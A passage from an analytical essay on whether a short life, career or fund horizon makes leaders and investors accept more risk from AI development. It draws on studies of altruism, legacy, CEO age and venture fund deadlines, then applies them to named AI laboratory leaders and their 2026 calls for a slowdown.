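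The Malawi and Huntington's disease studies deserve more weight because participants made real decisions whose effects would last decades. They make it plausible that a leader who expected to die soon would invest less in slow safety work. But most participants were far from old age, and they were deciding for themselves and their children, not for everyone.

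## Do people with little time left care less about what comes after them?

The self-interest models include only what happens during a person's lifetime, but most people also care about what happens after they die. They write wills and save for grandchildren they may not see grow up. If an old person cares strongly about the people who will outlive them, they have much more to lose in a catastrophe than their own last ten or twelve years. The evidence suggests that older people care at least as much about others as younger people do, but most of that evidence concerns small sums of money.

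### Are older people more generous?

*Aging and altruism* (Sparrow, Swirsky and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies with 1,581 participants and found that older adults scored 0.61 standard deviations higher on altruism than younger adults. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen older person would score higher than a randomly chosen younger one about two-thirds of the time. The difference was smaller in studies whose older participants were very old.

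Older people often have more money, so giving may be less of a sacrifice for them. Sparrow and colleagues found that neither income nor education significantly changed the age difference. *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reached a different conclusion. Across 46 studies, the age difference was 0.31, about half what Sparrow and colleagues found, and it was statistically significant only where the older group had higher incomes. It was 0.41 in those nine studies, 0.25 in four studies where incomes were similar, and −0.20 in the one study where the older people were poorer.

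This is weak evidence that wealth explains the generosity. Four studies are too few to distinguish 0.25 from 0.41 or from zero. The study with poorer older people also appears to be the only one that measured comforting (the two estimates are identical), so its result may have little to do with income. Li and colleagues also cite an experiment in which older people still shared more after the researchers adjusted for socioeconomic status. Wealth probably explains only part of the difference.

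Recruitment could be a bigger problem. In several studies the young participants were university students, who may have come for money or course credit, while the older ones were volunteers from the community. People who volunteer are probably more helpful than average at any age.

Students are also the wrong comparison group for AI, since hardly anyone who decides its pace is under 35. *Age differences in prosociality across the adult lifespan* (2024), which combines 120 samples and 103,829 people, includes the middle-aged. Middle-aged people were more generous than young adults but did not differ from older adults. On this evidence, a 75-year-old leader is likely to be about as generous as a middle-aged one. These comparisons also don't separate the effects of age from those of birth year. Sparrow told Kara-Yakoubian (2021), in *Older adults exhibit more altruism than younger adults, meta-analysis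 finds*, that such cohort effects were a limitation of her own work.

The age difference in generosity also depends on what people are asked to give. Li and colleagues found a clear age difference in sharing money or goods (0.53) but no reliable one in helping (0.11), and they cite a study in which older people were less willing than younger people to donate their time. An old person who waits for safer AI gives up a chance of more years, which is very different from giving up part of a $10 bonus.

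Older people's generosity may also favour their own country. *Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior* (Cutler, Nitschke and colleagues, 2021) found that older people gave more but also favoured their own group more. Li and colleagues describe the result as older people donating more to national charities and less to international ones. In a Singapore study, however, older people gave more to socially distant others. If the first pattern holds for politicians, an old leader could care a great deal about the next generation of his own country and therefore want that country to win the AI race.

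### Reminders of death and thoughts of legacy

If thinking about death makes people kinder to future generations, a short life horizon would itself encourage caution. Kimberly Wade-Benzoni of Duke University and her colleagues tested whether it has this effect in *It's only a matter of time* (2012). In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, people had a chance to win $1,000 and could promise some of it to a charity that would help poor communities either now or at a future date. Some read a news story about a passenger who died in a freak aeroplane accident, and others read a neutral story. Those who had read about the death promised more to the future charity than to the present one, reversing the usual preference for helping people now.

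In the other experiment, participants played a vice-president of an energy company that had discovered a cheap new energy source, and decided how much the company should use today and how much to leave for others. A reminder of death made them leave more for future users, especially if they felt connected to those users. This role is closer to an AI executive's position, although the scenario was hypothetical.

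Later work gives reason for doubt. Many Labs 4 tried to repeat a classic experiment on death reminders and could not reproduce the effect under any conditions, according to FORRT's replication entry *Role of consciousness and accessibility of death-related thoughts in mortality salience effects*. That experiment was not about future generations, so the failure does not refute Wade-Benzoni's results, but it makes them less believable until someone repeats them. The effect on behaviour is probably the least reliable step, since FORRT's *Testing the Death Thought Suppression and Rebound Hypothesis* records a successful attempt to prompt thoughts of death. In any case, reading about a stranger's accident is very different from knowing that one has about ten years left.

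In one experiment, people gave more to an environmental charity after thinking about their legacy. *How Will I Be Remembered?* (Zaval, Markowitz and Weber, 2015) randomly assigned 312 Americans to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for, or to write nothing. Everyone then chose how much of a possible $10 lottery prize to give to a tree-planting charity. Those who had written the essay gave $3.34 on average, compared with $2.31 for the others, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations.

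Because the comparison group wrote nothing, the act of writing might have made the difference. Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action*, dealt with this by asking their comparison group to explain how to make scrambled eggs. They also recruited evenly across ages, with 988 people from 18 to 87 in the final sample. These were the average donations:

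| Age | Wrote about eggs | Wrote about legacy |
|---|---|---|
| 18–35 | $2.90 | $3.52 |
| 36–52 | $3.45 | $3.61 |
| 53–87 | $3.71 | $4.54 |

The legacy essay raised donations by about 54 cents on average, roughly half the increase in the original experiment. The researchers had expected it to work best on older people, but the differences in its effect between age groups could have been due to chance. Young adults cared less about their legacy than the other two groups, who did not differ from each other. As with generosity, the change came before middle age, not near the end of life.

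The replication has weaknesses. Zaval worked on both studies, and the new essay question mentioned having a positive impact on the environment, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) review research on whether appealing to future generations increases climate action, and call the evidence that it does "suggestive but limited".

The essay did not make people think of death more readily, so people apparently don't need to feel close to death to care about their legacy. A 40-year-old founder can care as much about legacy as an 80-year-old president.

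Two other findings could affect how a concern for legacy works in an AI company. In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues found signs that legacy prompts change behaviour only when people feel some control over the outcome. An executive who believes a rival will build the same system anyway may therefore care about future generations and still not slow down. *Leaving a legacy*, by Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky, reports six experiments in which people felt more concern for their legacy when passing on burdens than when passing on benefits. An AI launch passes on both, so a leader who thinks mainly about the cures AI could bring may feel less responsible for the danger than one who thinks mainly about what could go wrong.

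Groups also respond to legacy messages. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* reports a game in which players had to contribute to a shared effort against climate change. They cooperated well when they themselves would benefit, but struggled to when only future generations would. Messages about death, the players' power over later generations and their duty to them restored cooperation. This is encouraging for agreements between AI laboratories, which are similarly tempted to let others make the sacrifice.

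### Parents and older voters

Having children gives people a stake in the decades after their death, but the desire to leave a legacy doesn't depend only on parenthood. In a pilot study of 245 Americans, Zaval and colleagues found that people with stronger legacy motives intended to do more for the environment, even after adjusting for whether they were parents. People can also direct a legacy outside their families. *The Andrew Carnegie Effect* (Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni, 2025) found that a short exercise in thinking about legacy led people to allocate more wealth to collective causes. A childless leader may therefore care as much about the future as a grandparent does.

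To measure the effect of parenthood, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they have a child. Comparing parents with childless people would not be enough, because those who choose to have children may already have been more hopeful about the future.

It is hard to tell from older people's votes on school taxes and climate policy how much they care about the future, even though they pay now and will miss much of the benefit. A pensioner who opposes a school tax may have little income to spare, or may come from a generation that left school early and managed without more education. One who supports it may own a house that will sell for more near a good school. Like studies of risk-taking, studies of voting also have difficulty separating the effects of age from those of birth year.

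Wickersham and colleagues surveyed people only once, so they cannot separate the two. But among people who wrote about eggs, the oldest group intended to do about as much for the environment as the youngest. The actions included sharing a car, which is much less demanding than paying a carbon tax. Still, the result does not suggest that people stop caring about the climate when they will not live to see most of the damage.

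### What a grandchild does to the cutoff

Caring about a grandchild can sharply lower the highest risk of catastrophe an old person would accept. The 75-year-old with 12 years left had a cutoff of 62.5 per cent for AI that immediately adds 20 years to everyone's life. Suppose they have a ten-year-old grandchild with 70 years left, and value each of the grandchild's years half as much as one of their own. Without AI, the weighted total is 12 + 35 = 47 years. With successful AI, it is 32 + 45 = 77 years. The cutoff falls to 1 − 47/77, or 39 per cent. If they valued the grandchild's years as much as their own, it would be 33 per cent, the same as for a 40-year-old who cares about nobody else.

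Caring about a grandchild does not always favour caution. It pulls the grandparent's cutoff towards the grandchild's own, which depends on what AI would do:

| What successful AI does | 75-year-old alone | Ten-year-old alone | 75-year-old who gives the child half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 20 years straight away | 62.5% | 22% | 39% |
| Adds 20 years, but only for people still alive 30 years after launch | 12% | 16% | 15% |
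| Gives everyone 1,400 years | 99.1% | 95% | 97.8% |

If the medicine takes 30 years to arrive, the grandparent will probably miss it but the child may not, so love for the child makes the grandparent willing to accept slightly more risk. (This row again assumes constant death rates, which understate a ten-year-old's chance of reaching 40.) If AI would bring 1,400 years of life, the child has so much to gain that the grandparent would still accept almost any risk. Concern for a living grandchild therefore doesn't prevent the extreme cutoffs in Bostrom's simplest model. It matters more for timing, because a child has time to wait for a safer launch.

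The example where AI immediately adds 20 years supports Bostrom's point that younger people's concern for their parents may cancel this effect. If the 40-year-old gives half weight to the years of a 75-year-old parent, their cutoff rises from 33 to 39 per cent. The grandparent's cutoff had fallen to the same level, so the gap between the ages disappears. If the 40-year-old also has a ten-year-old child and gives the child half weight, their cutoff returns to 33 per cent and the gap partly reopens.

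Bostrom is less sure about friendship, because the very old have lost many friends and the very young have not had time to make many. He also notes that if society gives extra weight to the old because they are worse off, it indirectly does the same for the younger people they love. This would slightly favour a later launch.

His argument that the effects cancel applies to whole populations, but a handful of people decide the pace of AI. A 75-year-old leader almost certainly has no living parents to save, so any concern for family would mainly be for younger people. If AI's benefits would be modest and quick, that concern makes the leader more careful than pure self-interest would.

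### When the legacy is the technology

A leader may instead want to be remembered for building superintelligence. This raises the cutoff for acceptable risk, unlike an existing legacy, which lowers it.

Suppose the 75-year-old has no grandchildren but has founded a university, and values its survival as much as 20 years of their own life. A catastrophe would destroy the university, while successful AI would leave it unchanged. In the example where AI immediately adds 20 years of life, not launching is now worth 32 years to them and a successful launch is worth 52, so the highest risk they would accept falls from 62.5 to 38 per cent. Suppose instead that they care nothing for the university but value credit for building AI as much as 20 years of life. They get the credit only if the launch succeeds, so not launching is worth 12 years, a successful launch is still worth 52, and the cutoff rises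 to 77 per cent. Two people of the same age, with equally strong legacy motives, would disagree about every risk between 38 and 77 per cent.

Fear of disgrace might restrain a leader who wants glory from risking an accident that could kill a million people, because survivors would remember who caused it. That fear is a weaker deterrent against risking extinction, which would leave nobody to blame the leader.

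For leaders who want credit, time in office also matters more than years of life. A chief executive who wants to be known for launching superintelligence has to do it before leaving office, even if they expect to live another forty years. The founder of a university, by contrast, can leave a dangerous decision to a successor and still have a legacy.

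## How do career and fund horizons change the risks executives and investors take?

Most chief executives leave their jobs long before they die, so their career horizon is usually shorter than their life horizon. Company records are a better guide to how powerful people behave than survey answers or choices about a $10 lottery prize, because they show what executives did with large sums of money. In these records, executives who expect to leave soon sometimes invest less in the future, but they don't seem to take more risks. Younger chief executives tend to run riskier companies.

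### What a career horizon should do

Suppose a research programme costs $50 million a year for four years and earns nothing until the fifth. A chief executive who retires in two years will report only costs, and a successor will report the profits. American companies generally have to subtract research spending from profits straight away, so cancelling the programme would raise this year's profit and any bonus that depends on it. Economists call this incentive to favour short-term results before leaving the horizon problem. The theoretical paper *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism* predicts that managers will manipulate results more in their final years even if shareholders give them the best-designed pay possible.

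Approaching retirement could also improve an executive's decisions. Someone who no longer worries about keeping the job has less reason to protect a favourite project, hoard cash or resist a good takeover offer.

Theory is just as divided about whether a long career ahead makes young executives cautious or bold. Their pay for decades to come depends on how capable boards and investors think they are. That gives them reason to copy their peers if one visible failure would end their careers, but to gamble if boards mostly notice spectacular successes.

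### Do departing executives cut research?

The classic evidence for the horizon problem is *Executive incentives and the horizon problem* (Dechow and Sloan, 1991), which found that companies spent less on research and development in the years before their chief executives left. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) suggested that poor performance explained these cuts. A struggling company may cut research spending and also lose its chief executive, even one who was never thinking about retirement.

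Gibbons and Murphy also expected chief executives to cut research and advertising before leaving, but *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?* found that this spending tended to be highest in their final years. This is evidence against the idea that departing executives usually abandon long-term projects. It doesn't show that they favour such projects, because spending may have risen as their companies grew, which companies often do over time.

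Cazier (2011), in *Measuring R&D curtailment among short-horizon CEOs*, argues that much of the disagreement about whether chief executives cut research spending before retirement comes from differences in method. Most of the evidence for cuts came from comparing different chief executives with each other. But a 63-year-old who runs a railway might spend 1 per cent of its revenue on research, and a 45-year-old who runs a software company 20 per cent, without the older one having cut anything. Cazier followed the same chief executives over time, in a broad sample of S&P 1500 companies, and found no evidence of cuts before retirement.

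Fixed-term contracts offer another way to separate career horizon from age. The management magazine strategy+business describes a study in which chief executives on five-year contracts spent 20 per cent more on capital projects in the first year than in the last. Investment fell by 8 per cent in the second-last year and by another 9 per cent in the final year. The author adjusted for age, so the fall was not simply due to the executives getting older. But boards can renew contracts, so an executive in the last year of one may cut spending to impress the board, rather than because they don't care what happens later.

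Aktas, Boone and colleagues (2019), in *Reductions in CEO Career Horizons and Corporate Policies*, came closer to the ideal test, in which someone's horizon shrinks and little else changes. They searched for news about the chief executives of American listed companies between 1992 and 2015. They found 60 who stayed in office after falling seriously ill themselves or after a close relative fell seriously ill or died. These executives went on to leave sooner than others did. Their companies changed in the following ways compared with similar companies:

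| Outcome | Change after the illness or death |
|---|---|
| Research spending | Down by 0.75% of assets, from an average of 6.5% |
| Capital spending | Down by 1.84% of assets, from an average of 3.1% |
| Dividends and share buybacks | Up by 2.45% of assets |
| Operating performance and share returns | Higher |
| Manipulation of earnings | No increase |
| Chief executive's pay | No increase |
| Chance that another company buys the firm | No change |

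Research spending fell by about a ninth and capital spending by more than half. These cuts fit the horizon problem, although the rise in share returns suggests that some of the lost investment had been wasteful. Better operating results alone would be weaker evidence of waste, because cutting research raises profits for a while anyway. The executives were not acting recklessly, since they were investing less and returning cash to shareholders.

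The data cover each executive before and after the shock, so neither birth year nor the kind of company that hired them can explain the change. Grief or medical treatment might explain it, since a distracted executive may start fewer projects. Illness may also have made some of them more cautious, as it did the Germans whose health Decker and Schmitz tracked. The sample is also small, and it leaves out 16 people whose companies replaced them within a year. Some of the sickest executives were probably in that group.

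Executives who had expected to stay long and those who had expected to leave soon both cut investment, but the improvement in performance came mainly from the first group. This favours the horizon explanation, because that group had more of a career to lose.

### Selling the company at 65

The chief executive of an acquired company usually loses their job. That could mean giving up ten years of pay and status at 55, but perhaps nothing at 65. *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2015) tested whether this affects which companies get sold, using American public companies from 1989 to 2007. A company whose chief executive was just below retirement age had about a 4.4 per cent chance each year of receiving a successful bid. When the chief executive was 64 to 66, the chance was 5.8 per cent, about a third higher.

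The result is persuasive because the rise is abrupt. People don't suddenly change temperament at 65, and people born a year apart are much alike, but many plan to retire at that age. Jenter and Lewellen found little support for two other explanations, that older executives wanted to cash in their shares or that they had no successor.

Having little time left does not seem to have made executives near 65 careless about price. Buyers paid slightly higher premiums over the market price for their companies, though the difference could be due to chance. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that younger executives had been blocking sales that would have benefited shareholders, and that weak boards let them. The jump in sales at retirement age was much smaller in companies with stronger governance, falling from 2.4 percentage points to 0.7 with an improvement of one standard deviation on the study's governance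 index.

Here the executives with long career horizons put themselves first. A short horizon removed a selfish motive, much as a senator leaving office no longer needs donors. But the effect concerns willingness to give up a job, not willingness to take a risk. It also seems to require some warning. Aktas and colleagues found no increase in sales of companies after an illness or death, and they suggest that these executives may not have had time to plan one.

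### Younger executives and bolder companies

Several large studies compare older and younger chief executives. Serfling (2014), in *CEO age and the riskiness of corporate policies*, found that companies with older chief executives have steadier share prices, spend less on research and spread their business over more activities. The sample covered more than 2,300 companies and 4,400 chief executives from 1992 to 2010, according to strategy+business' *Young CEOs’ Risks Can Pay Off*. A 25 per cent increase in age, for example from 55 to 69, was associated with share prices a little over 4 per cent less volatile and research spending 8 per cent lower. A share price that typically moved by 40 per cent a year would move by about 38 per cent. Companies were riskiest when both the chief executive and the next most powerful executive were young.

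Yim (2013), in *The acquisitiveness of youth*, found that a company was about 30 per cent less likely to announce an acquisition if its chief executive was 20 years older. Yim attributes this to career horizon, because buying another company tends to bring the chief executive a large and permanent pay rise. An extra $500,000 a year is worth $10 million to someone with 20 years left in the job, but $2 million to someone with four. The age effect was strongest where executives could expect or influence a large rise after a deal and was absent for other investments, a pattern that a general decline in boldness with age would not easily produce.

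*Career concerns and the busy life of the young CEO* (Li, Low and Makhija, 2017) also found that younger chief executives expand and sell off businesses more boldly. They tend to buy existing plants, while older executives prefer to build new ones. According to CBS News' *The Trouble with Younger CEOs*, the study used US Census data from 1988 to 2005 and compared chief executives under 50 with those over 60. About a quarter of the companies entered or left a line of business each year, and having a young chief executive raised the probability by 10 to 15 per cent. If that increase is proportional, the yearly chance rises from 25 to about 28 per cent.

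In their 2011 working paper, Li, Low and Makhija interpret young chief executives' buying and selling of businesses as an attempt to signal confidence and ability. They also linked young chief executives to more efficient plants, but in the published version they claim only that the busier style does not appear to hurt efficiency. Either way, a young executive who buys and sells businesses to look decisive is taking risks because of the long career ahead.

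These comparisons isolate the effect of horizon less well than the jump at 65 does. Serfling also found that cautious companies tend to hire older chief executives and adventurous companies younger ones, so part of the age difference in risk-taking may exist before the executive arrives. Cohort effects could also contribute. In *Shaped by Booms and Busts*, Schoar and Zuo found that managers who began their careers in recessions later borrowed less and spent less on research and equipment, apparently because of the kind of company where they got their first job.

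Young fund managers seem to behave quite differently from young chief executives. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, studied American fund managers between 1992 and 1994. Poor performance increased the chance of being fired more for younger managers than for older ones. The younger managers held more conventional portfolios and took less unsystematic risk, which comes from owning particular shares rather than from movements in the whole market.

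A hypothetical example shows why this caution makes sense. Suppose a young manager who copies everyone else has a 5 per cent chance of dismissal. An unusual bet is equally likely to beat the market, which cuts that chance to 2 per cent, or lag behind it, which raises the chance to 25 per cent. The bet increases the average chance of dismissal to 13.5 per cent, so the manager should avoid it even if clients would gain on average. An older manager with an established reputation might keep the job after a bad year.

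Chief executives' results are harder to compare with those of their rivals, and boldness may itself impress a board. The difference between the two jobs suggests that young people respond to what could end or advance their careers, rather than having a fixed taste for risk that comes with youth. Similarly, *CEO mobility and corporate policy risk*, by Çolak and Korkeamäki, reports that chief executives who can more easily move to another job run companies with riskier policies, presumably because failure would hurt them less.

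### Funds that have to end

A venture capital fund buys stakes in young private companies. Its managers, known as general partners, raise money from outside investors, known as limited partners, and agree to sell the fund's investments and return the money, with any gains, by a deadline. *Going Public with IPOs and SPAC Mergers* says this deadline is normally 10 to 12 years after the fund begins. Limited partners cannot easily withdraw their money, so the deadline protects them from managers who might otherwise keep it indefinitely.

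A fund that has to sell soon should prefer companies that have already proved themselves. Outsiders know much less about a very young company than its owners do, so they may offer too little for it. In a perfect market, the fund could always sell a promising company at a fair price, and the deadline would not affect which companies it chose.

Barrot (2017), in *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, found that funds choose more mature companies as they age and have less time left. In Barrot's 2014 draft, which used 3,435 funds from 1980 to 2010, older funds chose companies that were on average 3.5 years older and had been through more rounds of fundraising than those chosen by funds in their first three years. The shift also appeared when Barrot followed individual funds as they aged, so it doesn't just reflect differences between cautious and adventurous managers. Corporate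 funds and "evergreen" funds, which usually have no end date, showed no such shift. These checks make fund life one of the best tests of horizon in corporate finance, and here a short horizon leads to safer choices.

Deadlines also discourage slow projects. Barrot cites a 2011 National Venture Capital Association survey in which nearly 40 per cent of venture firms had moved money away from companies developing treatments for diseases such as cancer and diabetes, because regulators took so long to approve them. Software companies can show results much sooner.

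More recent evidence suggests that a fund with little time left is also less useful to the companies it backs. *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds* (Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues, 2025) used data on 1,043 first investments in very young Israeli companies to compare investments that the same fund made at different ages. Each extra year of fund age lowered the chance of a successful sale or stock market listing by up to 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 23.5 per cent. It also reduced the number of later investments a company received from the same fund by 27 per cent of the average. Older funds were less likely to put someone on the company's board, so a short financial horizon may weaken supervision as well as funding. Less complete American data showed the same decline in successful exits and later investments.

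Some funds gamble near the end of their lives. The general partners who manage a fund typically keep around 20 per cent of its profits but don't repay investors for losses. A fund that raised $100 million might now hold companies worth $80 million. A safe strategy would bring it to $85 million, and the managers would get no share of profits. A gamble with a 30 per cent chance of reaching $150 million and a 70 per cent chance of falling to $30 million would leave the fund with $66 million on average, but it would give the managers a 30 per cent chance of earning $10 million.

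Barrot finds that fund managers choose less innovative companies when early performance has been good, as we would expect if they have gains to protect. *Venture Capital Influence on Innovation* reports a similar pattern in biotechnology, where funds generally back less exploratory projects as they age, but those that have fallen below expectations keep taking risks. The effect of an approaching deadline therefore depends on how well the fund has performed so far.

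Venture firms also face a deadline for raising their next fund, and the pressure is greatest for new firms. Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, compared 433 stock market listings backed by young and established venture firms. The young firms listed younger companies, by about two years on average according to Pinheiro (2008), in *Venture Capital and Underpricing*. Young firms had also spent less time on the companies' boards, and timed listings to come before or during their own fundraising.

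This haste was expensive, because shares in the young firms' companies were more underpriced. If a company sells shares for $10 that trade at $13 the next day, its original owners have given up $3 a share. Gompers concludes that young venture firms accept such losses to build a reputation. Pinheiro's explanation is that a venture firm can look after only a few companies at once and has to list some early to make room for others. The timing of fundraising fits Gompers's account better, though a firm with more opportunities than it can handle would also want new money.

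Concern for reputation can encourage transparency rather than haste or showmanship. Gounopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Do CFO career concerns matter*, found that chief financial officers with longer career horizons preferred more transparency when their companies went public, because they had more future jobs to lose if investors later felt misled.

### When investors cannot lose more than they put in

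Limited liability means shareholders can lose the money they invested but do not have to pay the company's debts. This lets thousands of people own a company without risking their homes. It can also make dangerous projects attractive, because it caps investors' losses but not their gains.

Suppose a fund invests $10 million in a company that can follow one of two plans. The careful plan will certainly raise the value of the fund's stake to $14 million. The fast plan has a 90 per cent chance of raising it to $20 million and a 10 per cent chance of an accident. An accident would bankrupt the company and cause $200 million of damage that it could not pay for. The fund's stake would be worth $18 million on average under the fast plan, so the fund prefers it, even though the expected damage to other people is $20 million.

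The fund would choose the fast plan at any accident risk below 30 per cent. If it had to pay for all the damage, it would choose that plan only at a risk below 2.7 per cent. In this example, limited liability makes the fund's maximum acceptable risk 11 times as high, a far bigger effect than most of the differences between older and younger executives.

The effect doesn't depend on anybody's age, but a short financial horizon can strengthen it. A fund that sold its stake before the accident would not lose even its $10 million, unless buyers saw the danger and paid less. Chief executives may also be partly protected from losses. *Acquisitions and CEO Compensation Changes* (2021) describes earlier research on executives whose companies had bought others, which found that their wealth rose with the share price when the shares later did well but was unrelated to it when they did badly.

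Even without limited liability, investors would not pay for all the damage from a very large disaster. An investor with $50 million besides their shares would lose only that additional $50 million, and would still choose the fast plan at any risk below 8.6 per cent. No one could collect damages after human extinction, but investors would die too, which gives them a personal reason for caution that the value of their shares does not capture.

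### Risks to a company and risks to everyone else

Nearly all of these studies measure risk by effects on a company's owners, such as swings in the share price, or by business decisions such as acquisitions. A company can be risky in this sense without endangering anyone else, like a small drug developer that will go bankrupt if its only medicine fails. It can also be a steady investment while putting other people at risk, like a chemical plant that endangers the nearby town by saving money on filters. The steadier share prices of companies with older chief executives are therefore weak evidence that those executives are more careful with other people's safety.

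Measures of market-wide risk do not fill the gap. Peltomäki and colleagues (2021), in *Age, gender, and risk-taking*, found that the ages of chief executives and chief financial officers did not affect their companies' systematic risk, which is how strongly a company's shares move with the whole market. It measures how exposed the company is to a crash, not whether the company could cause one. Research spending is also an ambiguous measure, because a cut could mean fewer dangerous products or less work on making them safe.

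*Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies* (Kang, Kim and Kim, 2024) uses a more suitable measure, the toxic emissions from companies' plants. It tracks emissions from companies affected when courts in some American states adopted a doctrine that limited executives' chances of moving to other companies. Researchers could track industrial accidents or product recalls in the same way, and look for a change when a chief executive falls ill or reaches 65.

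Without more studies of this kind, it's risky to assume that executives who are careful with their own careers will be careful with public safety. Young fund managers protect their careers by holding what other managers hold. If every company in an industry is taking the same dangerous risk, as some people fear AI developers are, a young executive's safest career move may be to take it too.

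## What do the horizons of AI laboratory leaders and their investors suggest?

The best-known leaders of American AI laboratories are between their early forties and mid-fifties, so most can expect to live several more decades. One of their most prominent backers, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is 69 and favours speed more openly than any of them. Although this contrast fits the claim that people with less time left accept more AI risk, most of what Son and the laboratory leaders have said and done has better explanations than age.

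### Who they are

| Person | Age in December 2026 | Role | Financial stake | Public position on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | 41 | Co-founder and chief executive of OpenAI | Told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no OpenAI shares | Slow down together |
| Dario Amodei | 43 | Co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic | Founder's stake in a company listed since November | Slow down, but no general pause |
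| Demis Hassabis | 50 | Co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind | Executive of Alphabet, which owns the laboratory | Supports Amodei's direction but fears bad regulation |
| Elon Musk | 55 | Founder and chief executive of SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI | Large shareholder | Agrees with Amodei |
| Liang Wenfeng | About 41 | Founder of DeepSeek | His hedge fund paid for the laboratory | No similar call |
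| Yang Zhilin | Mid-thirties | Founder of Moonshot | Founder's stake | No similar call |
| Masayoshi Son | 69 | Founder and chief executive of SoftBank, a large OpenAI investor | Large SoftBank shareholder | Wants to be first to superintelligence |

All seven are founders, who can often choose when to leave, so studies of hired executives approaching retirement fit them poorly. The main non-founder among the people who set the pace of AI development is Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher. Alphabet put him in charge of the laboratory in August 2026, when Hassabis became the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted to step back from daily operations to focus on the broader development of AI. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that the change followed delays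 to models and several prominent departures. Because Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory, his opinions may reveal less about DeepMind's next training run than they would have a year ago.

The two Chinese founders probably have at least as many years ahead of them as the Americans, but *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports no sign of a similar change of heart in China. Their silence is weak evidence of what they think. In the interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026), the journalist says that China's Communist Party champions AI and that protest there is risky.

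### What they say about illness, age and ambition

Amodei has written more openly than the others about illness. He trained as a biologist, hoping to find treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected him and his family. He moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would eventually speed up that work more than anything else. His father died shortly before a cure was found, and Amodei had an early cancer himself. Both gave him further reasons to want medical progress quickly. He says he feels this "urgency personally", and believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. But he writes about what medicine can do for patients in general, and doesn't say he hopes AI will extend his own life.

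Son talks about his age in terms of what he still wants to achieve. At 19 he drew up a fifty-year career plan in which he would hand over the business in his sixties. At SoftBank's shareholder meeting in June 2026, he said he was 68, still healthy and playing table tennis with young employees, and that he had become "more greedy". Jiji Press' *Masayoshi Son Vows to Lead SoftBank Group for Another Decade* reports that he now intends to stay for another 10 or 15 years, until he is between 78 and 83. He wants to spend his seventies pursuing artificial superintelligence, and to be the best in the world at it. According to Constellation Research's *The world according to Softbank CEO Masayoshi Son*, he said he "cannot be retired" because he wants SoftBank to control AI models, chips, robots and data centres.

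In Son's case, enthusiasm for AI seems to have lengthened his career horizon. He told shareholders that SoftBank was like a goose that could keep laying golden eggs for 40 years, well after he plans to leave. Two years earlier, he had also described superintelligence as his life's purpose, saying, "I think I was born to realize ASI" (Fortune, 2024).

Hassabis mostly talks about curiosity. He would like to work out the next level of physics with an AI system and some great human scientists. He also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, and expects the public to feel AI's benefits first in health. He made these remarks in a Wall Street Journal interview, reported by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). He also argued there that governments that legislate before they understand a technology will almost certainly regulate it wrongly,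 which he thinks is worse than not regulating it at all.

Altman has described pace as a matter of duty. In *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, he told Shontell (2026) that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if he needed to pause or stop. Taken literally, this sets his risk cutoff at zero, while the self-interest models all give a 41-year-old man a higher cutoff when AI would lengthen his life. He sets a looser standard in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), where he says OpenAI should not train or release a model unless the company can make a credible case that people can control and monitor it. A credible case still leaves some risk, and he hasn't said how much he would accept.

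### Four leaders call for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress. The same day, Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed, and Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction. The four were then aged 41 to 55, and their laboratories compete fiercely.

These four leaders don't fit the simplest prediction of the age claim, that older leaders push for more speed. Musk, the oldest, was the first to agree, and Altman, the youngest, agreed before Hassabis. A difference of a few hours is weak evidence, though, and none of them has published the highest risk he would accept.

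Adding Son makes the record look more like the prediction, because the oldest of the five is also the most eager. But even if age had no effect, there would be a one-in-five chance that the most eager person was also the oldest. Son's job also differs from the others', because he invests in a laboratory and doesn't have to decide whether a particular model is safe to train.

Support for this slowdown would be a poor test of age even with many more leaders. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Shontell reports that his estimate of the chance of catastrophe has been between 10 and 25 per cent. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and that two years of safety work would halve it. Using the American death rates for men, a selfish man's chance of living to see the launch and surviving it would change as follows:

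| Age now | Launch now (20% risk) | Launch in two years (10% risk) | Launch in two years (18% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 80% | 89% | 81% |
| 55 | 80% | 88% | 81% |
| 69 | 80% | 86% | 78% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% | 73% |

If two years of work halves the risk, everyone in their forties, fifties and sixties does better by waiting, and even the 80-year-old loses nothing. A 43-year-old and a 69-year-old would disagree only if the work barely reduced the risk, as in the last column. A 69-year-old who opposed the slowdown might therefore doubt that it would work or that the danger was large. The claim that his age explains his opposition holds only if he would still oppose the slowdown when he agreed with Amodei on both points.

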